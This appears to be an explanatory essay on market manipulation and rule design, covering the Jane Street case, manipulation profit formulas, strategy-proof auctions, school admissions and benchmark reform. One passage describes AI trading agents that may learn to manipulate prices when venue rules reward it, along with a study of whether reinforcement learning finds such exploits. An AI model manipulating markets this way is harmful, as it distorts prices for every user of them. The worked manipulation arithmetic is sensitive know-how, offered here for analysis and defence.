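# Removing the incentive to manipulate by redesigning the market instead of the trader

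## Manipulation and the two places to stop it

Market manipulation is trading or placing orders to distort a price or mislead other traders, and profiting from the distortion. The manipulator may well lose money on the trades that move the price, but profit from a second, larger contract whose payout depends on that price. A market operator can try to stop this by screening, instructing or punishing traders, or by changing the market's rules so that the loss on the trades is no longer worth taking.

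India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), alleges that the US trading firm Jane Street followed this pattern on a large scale on 17 January 2024. The allegation is in SEBI's interim order of July 2025, which the National Stock Exchange of India circulated to its members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). In the morning, according to SEBI, the firm bought 43.7 billion rupees of bank shares and futures aggressively enough to hold up the Bank Nifty, an index of twelve bank stocks. Meanwhile it built an options position 7.3 times as large that would gain if the index fell. From just before noon it sold the shares and futures, the index dropped, and the options gained. SEBI calculates that the firm lost 616 million rupees (about $7 million) on the shares and futures that day and made 7.35 billion rupees (about $87 million)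 on the options (dollar figures use the exchange rate in Fortune, 2025).

Jane Street denies manipulation, as Bloomberg's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported. The firm told SEBI in 2024 that the trades served to "remove unwanted delta", meaning to offset its options' exposure to moves in the index. In October 2026 SEBI said it was still investigating the matter, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and the appeal tribunal had yet to decide which records the regulator must hand over. By then SEBI had lifted its ban on the firm's trading, after the firm placed the alleged gains in escrow.

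### Orders, prices and contracts

Many exchanges match trades through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A buyer in a hurry takes the cheapest sell orders first, then the next cheapest, so a large purchase drives the price up. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. The spread, the gap between the highest buy order and the lowest sell order, is a cost to anyone who buys and soon sells again.

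In a call auction, the exchange instead collects orders for a time and then executes them together at one price. India's exchanges began setting closing prices this way on 3 August 2026, with a ten-minute auction from 3:20 pm. By 19 August, SEBI had alleged manipulation in the closing auction too (IANS, 2026, *SEBI flags alleged manipulation in first Closing Auction Session order*). The regulator has since reportedly lifted the trading ban in that case (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Sebi lifts ban on JPMorgan unit, Mansi in CAS manipulation charges*).

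A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, called its underlying. Some derivatives end with delivery of the underlying. Others end with a cash payment that usually depends on a benchmark. A benchmark is a published price, calculated with a fixed formula, that other contracts use for settlement or valuation. The formula uses trades or quotes from a set period, called the fixing window.

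Cash settlement gives traders an opportunity to manipulate prices. In Kumar and Seppi's (1990) model, an investor with no private information takes a futures position, then trades the underlying asset to move the settlement price, and profits on average. *Pricing and Hedging Financial Derivatives in Merger&Acquisition Deals with Price Impact* (2026) also finds that cash-settled contracts are more exposed to manipulation than physically delivered ones, because a broker who has hedged with shares must sell them at the settlement date.

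Contract volume also often greatly exceeds the trading that feeds the benchmark, as Zhang (2018) observes in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*. On the January day that SEBI examined, turnover in Bank Nifty options, converted to an equivalent amount of shares, was 353 times the turnover in the twelve underlying stocks. About 1.6 million entities traded the options, while fewer than 5,000 traded all of the top three stocks.

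The manipulation described so far is trade-based, meaning that the trader moves the price through real purchases and sales. Order-based manipulation relies on orders that the trader hopes will never be filled. Its standard form is spoofing, which uses such orders to give a false impression of supply or demand. Someone who wants to buy at a low price might post large sell orders, wait for others to lower their prices, buy from them, and cancel the sell orders. The false orders cost nothing unless another trader accepts them before the spoofer cancels them, so the arithmetic that follows, which counts the cost of real purchases, does not cover spoofing.

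### When a distorted price pays

Suppose a trader holds Q contracts, each of which pays one dollar more for every dollar the benchmark rises. Before settlement, the trader buys x units of the underlying. Each unit moves the price by L dollars and costs s dollars in spread and fees. The prices of these purchases have weight w in the settlement price, where w = 1 means the settlement price depends only on them.

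The purchases raise the market price by Lx and the benchmark by wLx, so the contracts gain wLxQ. Against that, the trader overpays. The first unit costs the fair price and the last costs Lx more than that, an average excess of Lx/2. If the trader later resells everything at the fair price, the loss is Lx²/2. Spread and fees take another sx:

profit = wLxQ − Lx²/2 − sx

The first unit adds wLQ to the value of the contracts and costs s. Each further unit adds the same amount and costs more than the one before. Manipulation is therefore profitable only if wLQ exceeds s, and the most profitable size is then (wLQ − s)/L.

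For example, suppose the trader holds 10 million contracts, each unit bought raises the price by $0.00000001 (so a million units raise it by one cent), and spread and fees come to $0.03 per unit. With w = 1, the first unit adds ten cents to the value of the contracts and costs three cents in spread and fees. The most profitable trade is 7 million units, which raises the price by seven cents and the value of the contracts by $700,000. The trader overpays for the units by $245,000 and pays $210,000 in spread and fees, leaving a profit of $245,000. If the purchases count for only a fifth of the settlement price (w = 0.2), the first unit adds only two cents and still costs three, so a purchase of any size loses money.

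Much of this result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the trader resells at the fair price. The trader loses less if they can sell while the price is still high, and more if their own sales push it below fair value. The second is that price impact is linear in trade size, which the sharp threshold requires. If small trades move the price by proportionately more than large ones, a small push can be profitable even where the formula rules it out. If impact grows as the square root of trade size, some small push is profitable at any positive weight, although lowering the weight still shrinks the profit. The formula also takes the trader's position as given and assumes that its price does not already allow for manipulation.

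### Changing the terms or changing the trader

A rule can change any of the quantities in the condition, and a penalty adds another term. The table gives the level at which manipulation stops being profitable in the example with w = 1, with everything else held fixed.

| What changes | Level at which no size pays | A rule that would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (w) | 0.3 or less | Average the settlement price over a longer window |
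| Impact (L) | $0.000000003 per unit or less | Take the price from a deeper market or a busier hour |
| Cost (s) | $0.10 per unit or more | Charge a fee on trades in the window |
| Outside stake (Q) | 3 million contracts or fewer | Cap the position a trader may carry into settlement |
| Expected penalty | $245,000 or more | Fine manipulators: the fine times the chance of paying it |

These measures burden honest users in different ways. A fee applies to everyone who trades in the window, and a cap restricts large hedgers as well as manipulators. Averaging looks gentler, but the history of benchmark reform shows that it also has drawbacks for people who need to trade at the benchmark.

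The best direct evidence that the weight matters comes from Polymarket, a prediction market where users bet on events and prices. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied its five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the five minutes higher than it began. The contract first settled on the price at a single instant. In August 2026 Polymarket switched to an average over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds shifted the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The 921 wallets that the researchers had classed as manipulators made $7.4 million on suspect closes in the 79 days before the switch, and $8,000 in an equally long period after it. Their gains would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, since the researchers had picked those wallets for their earlier gains. But the burst of Bitcoin trading just before settlement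 also largely disappeared, which the choice of wallets would not explain. The data also suggest that impact matters, since 56% of the suspect closes fell in overnight hours, when a given sum moves the price most, against 40% of normal ones. The contract pays a fixed dollar, so the formula above fits it only loosely, but weight and impact each have an effect in the direction the formula predicts.

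Limits on the stake have a long history in futures markets. Dutt and Harris (2005), in *Position limits for cash‐settled derivative contracts*, built a model for setting them where surveillance is insufficient. India tightened its limits after the Jane Street order. Since October 2025, the National Stock Exchange of India has barred any entity from holding a net position in options on one index above 50 billion rupees during the day, or 15 billion at the end of it. SEBI put Jane Street's peak exposure on 17 January 2024 at 466 billion rupees. Such a cap limits only the positions that the exchange can see.

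Penalties depend on detection, so in the example a trader with a one-in-ten chance of paying would need to face a fine of $2.45 million to be deterred. Pirrong, in *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets*, a study of a 1989 episode in soybean futures, argues that deterrence is more efficient than prevention if regulators can detect manipulation with high probability. He thought standard statistics could detect it, but conceded that court and regulatory decisions had made convictions difficult. Penalties can also be slow, and the Indian case is still under investigation nearly three years after the trades.

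All these levers are environment-level design, which changes the rules, prices, information or actions that every participant faces without changing any participant. Penalties are a borderline case because the threat applies to everyone, but someone must recognise the act afterwards and often prove its purpose. Agent-level alignment changes what a participant aims at or is disposed to do, by training, instruction or selection. In the worked example, it leaves the $245,000 available and relies on the trader to decline it.

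Before banning Jane Street, the Indian regulator SEBI tried instructing it. In February 2025 the exchange, at SEBI's request, wrote to the firm advising it to avoid very large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI alleges that the firm was running such positions again in May, against its own commitments, and the index options were still available to profit from.

In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) apply the distinction to markets in which AI systems trade. They argue that alignment is a property of the trading venue's rules as well as of the agents, because the rules can make a behaviour "fragile, costly, or impossible". An agent that adapts to its rewards may learn to manipulate if the venue rewards manipulation, and they doubt that aligning the agents is enough there. This is a position paper and includes no experiment.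 *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason not to rely on vetting agents one at a time, because agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system when they interact.

Agent-level alignment has to work on every participant who could profit from manipulation, since one exception is enough to distort the price. A market rule works even on participants the operator has never met, but only if the operator gets the terms of the condition right, including the size of the stakes participants hold outside the market.

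### How much a rule can guarantee

A rule can make an act impossible. An exchange that refuses cancellations in the last minutes of an auction, for example, stops every trader from cancelling then, whatever their motives or skill. Inverso and colleagues class guarantees of this sort, such as respect for the priority of earlier orders, as properties of the mechanism itself, which a designer can specify formally and check. They treat manipulation of priority or timing as strategic, because it depends on how agents respond to the rules. A rule that makes an act impossible blocks only that act, so traders who cannot cancel may still distort the auction with orders they want filled.

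Making an act unprofitable is weaker than making it impossible. The trader can still do it, but cannot gain from it at any size. A designer might call such manipulation "unprofitable whatever the trader's objective", but this covers only strategies and intentions that depend on the modelled profit. A greedy trader, a cautious one and a program that has learned by trial and error all face the same loss, so the operator need not know which is trading.

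The guarantee does not cover an agent whose reward comes from something outside the sum. In the example with w = 0.2, a trader who secretly holds more than 5 million further contracts on another venue would find the push worthwhile again. So might someone willing to pay to move the price for a political end. The guarantee also lapses if market conditions change enough. If impact is more than 50% higher during an hour of thin trading, the original 10 million contracts are enough to make the push worthwhile.

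Many reforms only make manipulation less profitable. If the operator had cut the weight to 0.5 and stopped there, the best trade would have fallen from 7 million units to 2 million, and the profit from $245,000 to $20,000. A trader with scruples or better uses for the capital might then give up, but a program that searches for any positive return would not. The cut would still help enforcement, because an expected penalty of $20,000 would be enough to cancel the remaining profit.

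## What theory says about rules that make manipulation unprofitable

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write such rules. A mechanism turns participants' reports, such as bids or rankings, into an outcome. It is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others do. The textbook case is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

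### Why honest bidding is best in a second-price auction

Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. Only the highest rival bid affects this bidder. The table shows the bidder's gain or loss when that bid is $80 and when it is $120.

| Highest rival bid | Bids $70 | Bids $90 | Bids $100 (honest) | Bids $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | Loses, $0 | Wins, gains $20 | Wins, gains $20 | Wins, gains $20 |
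| $120 | Loses, $0 | Loses, $0 | Loses, $0 | Wins, loses $20 |

When the rival bids less than $100, an honest bid of $100 wins at the rival's price. Bidding higher changes nothing, and bidding lower only risks losing a profitable purchase. When the rival bids more than $100, an honest bid loses, and the only way to win is to pay more than the painting is worth to the bidder. If the rival bids exactly $100, the bidder gains nothing whether they win or lose. The bidder's own bid affects whether they win but never the price they pay, so they have no reason to bid below their true value. In an ordinary auction, where winners pay their own bids, the best bid depends on what the bidder expects others to bid.

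Economists call honest bidding "weakly dominant" here because it is never worse than any other bid and is sometimes better. In many cells of the table, a false bid does as well as an honest one.

The proof also assumes that the bidder cares only about their own gain from the auction. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) calls such a player "selfish and greedy" and states the theorem only for them. A bidder who owns a share of the seller's business doesn't fit this assumption. If they expect a rival to bid $150, they may bid $140 for a painting worth $100 to them, to raise what the rival pays. This outside stake breaks the result in an auction, just as it does in a futures market.

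### Where the result breaks down

Bids must also be simultaneous, or at least hidden. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) gives an example in which bidders act in turn and see the earlier bids. The first bidder's value is 10, and the others follow an odd plan of bidding 9 if the first bid is exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. An honest bid wins at a price of 9, while a bid of 11 wins at a price of 0. Honesty is no longer always best, even though the payment formula is the same as before, because later bidders can react to earlier bids.

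Collusion is a more practical problem. Suppose two bidders value the painting at $100 and $80, and nobody else would pay more than $50. If everyone bids honestly, the winner pays $80. If the second bidder agrees to stay out, the price falls to $50, and the two can share the $30 they save. Strategy-proofness protects against a lie by one bidder, but not against bidders who coordinate. However, members of a ring who share the savings have a reason to join under several names. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) finds that this problem affects any ring that gives the item to the member who values it most and divides the whole surplus among members.

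A seller can also design an auction to resist collusion. In *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025), the seller has several items and offers the suspected colluders a price computed only from bids outside their group. They cannot lower that price by bidding low, so honest bidding is again the best strategy for every bidder. But the seller must know which bidders might be colluding, and a market operator often doesn't know this.

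The auctioneer may cheat too. A seller who sees a top bid of $100 and a second bid of $60 can invent a bid of $99 and collect $39 more. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) cites a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted taking advantage of high mail bids from a trusting elderly customer. Bidders who suspect this should bid as if they will pay their own bid, offering less than the item is worth to them. The same issue arises in financial markets with whoever decides the order of transactions.

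### The limits of strategy-proof rules

The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, showed that some group decisions cannot have a rule like Vickrey's. If a group must choose among three or more outcomes, any of which could win, and members may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule that leaves nothing to chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed member's favourite always wins. In an ordinary election where three candidates run and the one with the most votes wins, for example, a supporter of the weakest candidate often does better by voting for their second choice.

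Economists have found useful rules by relaxing the theorem's conditions. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) lists more than a dozen papers with strategy-proof rules that are not dictatorships.

One approach applies where preferences have a known shape, such as when each person is less happy the further the outcome is from their ideal. Suppose three people sharing an office want it at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and the rule picks the middle request. If they all ask for what they want, the office is set to 20. The person who wants 25 gains nothing by asking for 40, because the middle request is still 20, and asking for less than 20 would only make the room colder.

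Payments can also make manipulation unprofitable. Under the pivotal mechanism, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, participants report what a project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays an amount equal to the net loss this causes the others. If a project is worth $50 to one neighbour and costs the others $40 in nuisance, it goes ahead and that neighbour pays $40. Exaggerating would not reduce the payment, and reporting less than $40 would stop a project that leaves the neighbour $10 better off after paying.

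The third escape is to draw one member of the group at random and adopt the option that person names. Nobody then has a reason to name anything but their true favourite. The drawback is that everyone else may dislike the outcome.

None of these rules solves the benchmark problem by itself, because they elicit what people want rather than what is true. If banks set an interest-rate benchmark by taking the middle of their reports, a bank whose contracts gain from a high rate could honestly report the rate it wants and still give a false estimate of the market.

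Designers also rarely know what participants believe about each other. A rule that works only if bidders hold particular beliefs may fail if they don't. Robust mechanism design is the search for rules that do not depend on the designer's guesses about participants. The second-price auction meets this standard for honest bidding, since the table above requires no assumption about what the bidder expects. The seller may still want to estimate how much bidders value the painting, for example to set a minimum price, but a mistake there reduces revenue without giving anyone a reason to lie.

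The standard is harder to meet when one person's value depends on what another knows, as it does with shares. Designers then often settle for a weaker guarantee, that honest reporting is best for each person whatever the others know, as long as the others also report honestly. Under either standard, a rule that must work whatever participants believe cannot use some information the designer has, and it may raise less money or produce worse matches than a rule tailored to the participants.

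### When buying and selling back makes money

Traders on an exchange buy and sell rather than report preferences, so the closest equivalent of strategy-proofness is that nobody should be able to profit merely by moving the price with their trades. Huberman and Stanzl's *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004) formalizes this idea using round trips, which are series of trades in which purchases equal sales, so the trader ends with the position they started with. It defines a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit for a trader who has no special information.

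"Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage" (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) divides price impact into a permanent part, which moves all later prices, and a temporary part, which affects only the trade itself. Its main result is that if permanent impact stays the same over time, it must be proportional to trade size. Otherwise, a trader can profit from a round trip, which means buying and selling the same quantity.

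As a simple example, suppose that price impact grows with the square root of trade size, so buying one unit raises the price by 1, but buying nine at once raises it by only 3. Sales lower the price in the same way, and each trade takes place at the price after its own impact. For simplicity, the price starts at zero (starting at 100 would add 900 to both the cost and the proceeds).

1. The trader buys nine units one at a time, at prices of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. They cost 45 in total.
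2. The trader sells all nine at once. The price falls by 3, from 9 to 6, and the sale brings in 54.

The trader ends with no units and a profit of 9. If large trades had more than proportional impact, the trader could instead profit by buying in blocks and selling singly.

A fee can make a small manipulation unprofitable without stopping a larger one. With a fee of 1 on each unit traded, the round trip above would lose 9. But if the trader buys 90 units singly for 4,095 and then sells ten blocks of nine for 6,615, the profit after fees is 2,340. Huberman and Stanzl's proof also relies on profit growing with the square of the number of trades while transaction costs grow more slowly, so a patient trader with enough capital eventually earns more than the costs.

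The gain disappears if price impact is proportional to trade size. Selling the nine units at once would lower the price by 9, back to zero, and bring in nothing. Selling them one at a time would bring in 8 + 7 + … + 0 = 36, which is still 9 less than they cost. Temporary impact need not be proportional, and Huberman and Stanzl show that it can take quite complicated forms without making manipulation profitable.

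Their result also requires that liquidity, meaning how easily the market absorbs trades, does not improve too quickly. In one of their examples, the price starts at 10 and each unit traded moves it by 1 in the first two periods, but trades have no impact in the third. A trader who buys three units in each of the first two periods pays 13 and then 16 per unit, or 87 in all, and can then sell all six at 16, for 96. The trader makes 9 even though impact is proportional to trade size in every period. A trader could try this wherever a thinly traded session is followed immediately by a busy one.

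A similar problem can arise between two assets. If buying asset A raises the price of B by more than buying B raises the price of A, a trader can buy B, buy A to push up the price of B, sell B, and then sell A. In Huberman and Stanzl's example, this takes 22 single-unit trades and earns one dollar. To prevent this, buying A must raise the price of B by the same amount as buying B raises the price of A.

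### How well the model fits real markets

Albert Kyle's 1985 model gives a standard economic reason to expect proportional impact. Dealers in the model see only the total of all orders and cannot tell which come from someone with inside knowledge, so they adjust the price in proportion to that total. Huberman and Stanzl proved that an uninformed trader cannot profit in this model by pretending to be informed, contrary to what Fischer Black had suspected.

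Researchers who measure price impact, however, consistently find that the impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, which is the shape exploited in the nine-unit example. This does not prove that manipulation is profitable in real markets. *Price Impact* (2009) stresses that only proportional impact excludes manipulation "provided impact is permanent", and much of the impact in real markets may fade.

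Whether manipulation is profitable depends heavily on how price impact fades after a trade. Gatheral (2009), in *Price manipulation in models of the order book*, reports that if impact decays exponentially, it must still be proportional to trade size to rule out profitable manipulation. If it decays more slowly, following a power law, the speed of decay limits which other shapes are possible. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) looks for another way to reconcile a curved permanent impact with the absence of profitable round trips. Mastromatteo and Bouchaud (2014) build a model of the order book that reproduces the square-root pattern and prove that no manipulation of this kind is profitable in it. The square-root law can therefore hold in a market without profitable round trips, but only if prices recover in the right way after a trade.

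An exchange with an order book cannot set how prices recover, because that depends on how other traders respond. Huberman and Stanzl's model also assumes that those traders keep responding in the same way while someone buys 90 units in a row, which real dealers would probably notice. The theorem is most useful as a test for models and automated pricing rules, because if impact is permanent, constant and not proportional, some trading strategy can exploit it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) uses such a market to examine whether a learning program finds the exploit, which in its simplest form needs only two trading speeds.

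### An outside stake brings the profit back

The theorem covers only round trips in the market itself, so it gives no protection if the trader also holds a contract that settles on the price. In the proportional case above, buying nine units one at a time and selling them the same way loses 9. Suppose the trader also holds five contracts that each pay 1 for every rise of 1 in the price, and that they settle just after the last purchase. The price has risen by 9, so the contracts pay 45 and the trader makes 36 overall. In this example, any stake of more than one contract makes the manipulation profitable.

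In Kumar and Seppi's model of this kind of manipulation, the manipulators' profits fall to zero as their number grows, but the manipulation still affects liquidity in the limit. Low profits among manipulators are therefore poor evidence that a settlement rule is working well for everyone else.

Replacing cash settlement with delivery does not remove the problem either. Pirrong (2001), in *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts*, shows that for any cash-settled contract, an operator can design a delivery-settled one that is less vulnerable to cornering, in which a large buyer gains control of the supply. But the delivery-settled contract is more vulnerable to manipulation by large sellers. The operator therefore has to decide whether large buyers or large sellers are more likely to manipulate the market.

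### School admissions as a test

School admissions offer better evidence on how people behave when a strategy-proof rule replaces a manipulable one, because officials keep the rankings that families submit. Until 2005, Boston tried to give as many children as possible their first-choice school. Each school filled its seats from the children who had listed it first, giving priority to siblings and nearby families and breaking ties by lottery. It considered children who had listed it second only after that.

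Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a child who has the highest priority at her second-choice school. She lists her favourite school first and is rejected. By then, children who listed her second choice first have taken all its seats, so she ends up at her third choice. She would have got a seat at her second choice if she had listed it first.

Many parents understood this. In the 2001–02 data, 151 families ranked the popular Lyndon elementary school first, but only 45 ranked it second, where it would have been a wasted choice. The school district advised parents in its guide to consider less popular schools for a better chance of their "first choice". But of 159 elementary applicants who had listed more than one school and got none of them, 64% could have had a seat at one of their listed schools by removing oversubscribed schools from the top of the list.

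In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for a rule called deferred acceptance. Children again apply to their first choices, but schools hold seats only provisionally. A child whom one school rejects applies to the next on her list, and can displace someone with lower priority there. In the example above, the child would get her second-choice school after her first choice rejected her. Listing a favourite first doesn't hurt a child's chances at her other schools, so the rule is strategy-proof for families. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result doesn't apply because the rule has to handle only a restricted set of preferences, in which each family cares only about its own child's school.

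The guarantee that honesty is safe covers only one side of the market. In *The Economics of Matching* (1982), Alvin Roth showed that no procedure can always produce a stable match and also make honesty safe for everyone. A match is stable if no two parties would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. This was not a serious obstacle in Boston, because the city set the schools' priorities and the schools had nothing to report.

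The reform also made some families better off and others worse off. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models the old rule with "sincere" families, who list their true preferences, and "sophisticated" families, who choose the best list given what others do. A sincere family in effect loses its priority to sophisticated families at every school it does not list first. Sophisticated families do at least as well under the old rule as under the new one, if they settle on the outcome that suits them best. Pathak and Sönmez suggest that this may explain why the leader of a well-informed parents' group asked the city not to change the algorithm.

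Who benefits is less clear when many children share the same priority and a lottery decides between them. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, found that many sincere students may then prefer the old, manipulable rule and many sophisticated students may prefer the new one, so removing the incentive to manipulate helps some honest participants but can hurt others.

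### People who misreport when it cannot help

People may lie even when strategy-proof rules make lying pointless. The clearest field evidence comes from admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, which adopted a form of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships carried prestige, had no conditions attached, and in some cases were worth more than $20,000 a year, so almost nobody should prefer the place without one.

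Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organisers had repeatedly told applicants by email, by letter and on the website that misreporting could only hurt them. Misreporting is probably more common than this figure suggests, because the method cannot detect applicants who moved a favourite programme down the list.

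When Hassidim and colleagues surveyed applicants, they most often explained their misreporting by saying that their chances of funding were slim or that they wanted to improve their odds of admission. Applicants whom no programme found acceptable were twice as likely as others to misreport in this way. Many of them lost nothing, because no list would have won them a scholarship. Truthful reporting is only weakly dominant, so a misreport can leave the outcome unchanged, and people have little reason to correct a mistake that usually does no harm. But some applicants did lose funding they could have had. A market-design blog post on the published study, *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020), suggests confusion as a possible cause and notes that researchers have since found the same behaviour in other markets.

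Boston's advisers had planned for the possibility that families would keep their old habits after the rule changed. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran the new algorithm on lists that families had submitted under the old one. They found that 73.7% of elementary applicants would get their stated first choice, compared with 77.9% before, so the switch would do little harm even if nobody changed their behaviour at first.

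Traders may adapt faster than applicants, because a trader who loses money by pushing a price sees the loss quickly. Traders on Polymarket seem to have adapted this way. But a persistent trader can also do more damage than a persistent applicant, because a push that loses money still distorts the benchmark for everyone who uses it.

One response is to choose rules that make it easier to see that honesty is safe. The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, under which even the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. An auction in which the price rises until one bidder remains meets this standard, because a bidder who stays in while the price is below their value can still leave later without paying, while one who leaves now gets nothing. A sealed second-price auction would give the same result, but bidders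 have to work through the cases to see why honesty is safe. However, Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed that no procedure that is obviously strategy-proof for applicants can, in general, reproduce the results of deferred acceptance.

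## Changing how a benchmark price is calculated

A benchmark combines many trades, quotes or opinions into one number. Its administrator, the organisation that publishes it, decides which data to collect, over what period, and how to combine them. These choices determine how far one participant can move the number and how much that costs.

### Why a panel's estimates were cheap to distort

For decades the main interest-rate benchmark was LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. In principle it measured the rate at which large banks could borrow from each other without collateral. Each day the administrator asked a panel of banks to estimate their own borrowing costs, discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, and averaged the rest. *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) describes two reasons banks had to give false answers. During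 the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a low estimate made a bank look healthier, because each bank's estimate was public. Banks also held contracts that would gain if LIBOR moved in a particular direction. In February 2006, a Barclays trader wrote to the colleague who submitted the bank's estimates, "Would love to get a high 1m", meaning the one-month rate.

Discarding the highest and lowest reports limited a single bank's influence on LIBOR but did not remove it. Suppose sixteen banks honestly report 4.01%, 4.02% and so on up to 4.16%. The middle eight average 4.085%. If the bank that should report 4.05% reports 4.20% instead, the administrator discards the false figure as one of the four highest. But 4.13% then moves into the middle eight in place of 4.05%, and the average rises by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) to 4.095%. On $10 billion of contracts that pay three months'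 interest at LIBOR, one basis point is worth about $250,000.

A bank did not have to borrow or lend at the rate it reported for LIBOR, so a false report cost nothing in itself, and even a small outside stake in the rate made lying worthwhile unless the bank was caught. The stakes could also be very large, because contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on LIBOR and similar benchmarks. Yet banks made few of the three- and six-month loans to each other that the most widely used rates were meant to measure.

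The press reported manipulation of LIBOR in 2008, and regulators fined Barclays in 2012. Barclays was the first of a dozen firms that paid more than $9 billion in total, according to the economics blog Money and Banking. The penalties also made it riskier for any bank to contribute to a benchmark. By 2014, 18 of the 44 banks on the panel for EURIBOR, the euro equivalent of LIBOR, had left, according to the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014). A smaller panel gives each remaining bank more influence over the result.

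### How much manipulation to tolerate

International standards now call for benchmarks based on actual transactions, which cost money to distort. The administrator must still decide how much each transaction counts, and Duffie and Dworczak (2014) modelled that decision in *Robust Benchmark Design*.

The administrator in the model sees the price and size of each trade, but not who made it or what outside stake they hold, and cannot fine or reward anyone. Even an honest price is a noisy signal of the asset's true value. The benchmark is a weighted average of prices, and the weight on each price may depend on the size of the trade. Traders know how much they would gain from distorting the benchmark and decide whether to trade at a false price. The administrator anticipates how traders will respond and chooses the weights that minimise the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the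 benchmark and the true value.

Typically, no set of weights removes manipulation altogether, and even where such weights exist, they do not give the most accurate benchmark. Suppose the administrator has two trades, a large one that nobody can afford to distort and a small one that somebody can. Each price contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 cent. Using only the large trade prevents manipulation but gives a mean squared error of 1. Averaging the two prices lets the random errors partly cancel, which lowers the mean squared error to 0.5. If a manipulator pushes the small trade's price by 2 cents on one day in twenty, the average moves by 1 cent on those days. This adds 0.05 to the mean squared error, for a total of 0.55, which is still well below 1.

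The best formula depends on how common manipulation is. If someone manipulated the small trade every day, the average would have a mean squared error of 1.5, and the administrator would do better to ignore that trade. A formula that works well when only a few participants are opportunists may therefore work badly once many search for every available profit, as a learning agent might.

Duffie and Dworczak find that the best weights are close to zero for small trades, rise with size, and level off for large ones. Small trades get little weight because distorting them is cheap. According to their World Economic Forum article, oil traders reportedly sold a small amount at a loss to lower a benchmark price published by Platts, then bought shiploads at that price. The weights level off because the traders with the largest stakes would otherwise dominate the benchmark with very large trades.

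However, if a trade's weight stops growing above a certain size, traders can gain influence over the benchmark by splitting their trades. Suppose the weight equals the trade's size in millions of dollars, up to a maximum of 5. One trade of $20 million then has a weight of 5, but four trades of $5 million have a combined weight of 20. Under the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), each price counts in proportion to the amount traded, so splitting makes no difference. If the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting, VWAP is the best unbiased linear benchmark. The published version, Duffie and Dworczak's *Robust benchmark design* (2021), also identifies the only linear formula that withstands a certain form of collusion among traders, and presents the analysis as a foundation for VWAP.

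Jarrow and Li (2022) reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a large trader trades both the assets and the derivatives, and the market's ordinary price-setting conceals the manipulation. Volume weighting encourages manipulation, partly because it gives the large trader more influence on the price, while equal weighting discourages it. But giving every trade equal weight would again let traders move the benchmark cheaply with small trades. Equal weighting therefore seems better suited to prices that the administrator samples at set moments.

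### Mean or median

An administrator also has to choose what kind of average to use. In *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, Hernando-Veciana (2025) shows that this choice depends on whether the manipulator's costs grow with the size of each price change (variable costs) or are the same for every price changed, whatever the size of the change (fixed costs).

Suppose nine prices are all 100 and a manipulator wants the benchmark to be 101. If the benchmark is the mean, the manipulator must raise the prices by a total of 9, in any combination. If it is the median, the manipulator must raise five of the nine prices to at least 101. The table shows the cheapest way to do each.

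| Cost of manipulation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Variable only: the square of each move | Move all nine by 1, cost 9 | Move five by 1, cost 5 |
| Fixed only: 1 per price moved | Move one by 9, cost 1 | Move five by 1, cost 5 |

The mean is harder to manipulate in the first case and the median in the second. Hernando-Veciana proves that each is the hardest to manipulate in its case among all benchmarks that give the central price when prices are symmetric. When both costs matter and the honest prices all coincide, the best choice is a trimmed mean, which discards a share of the highest and lowest prices and averages the rest. It should discard more prices when fixed costs are more important. If some prices are harder to move than others, a mean should give the harder ones proportionally more weight.

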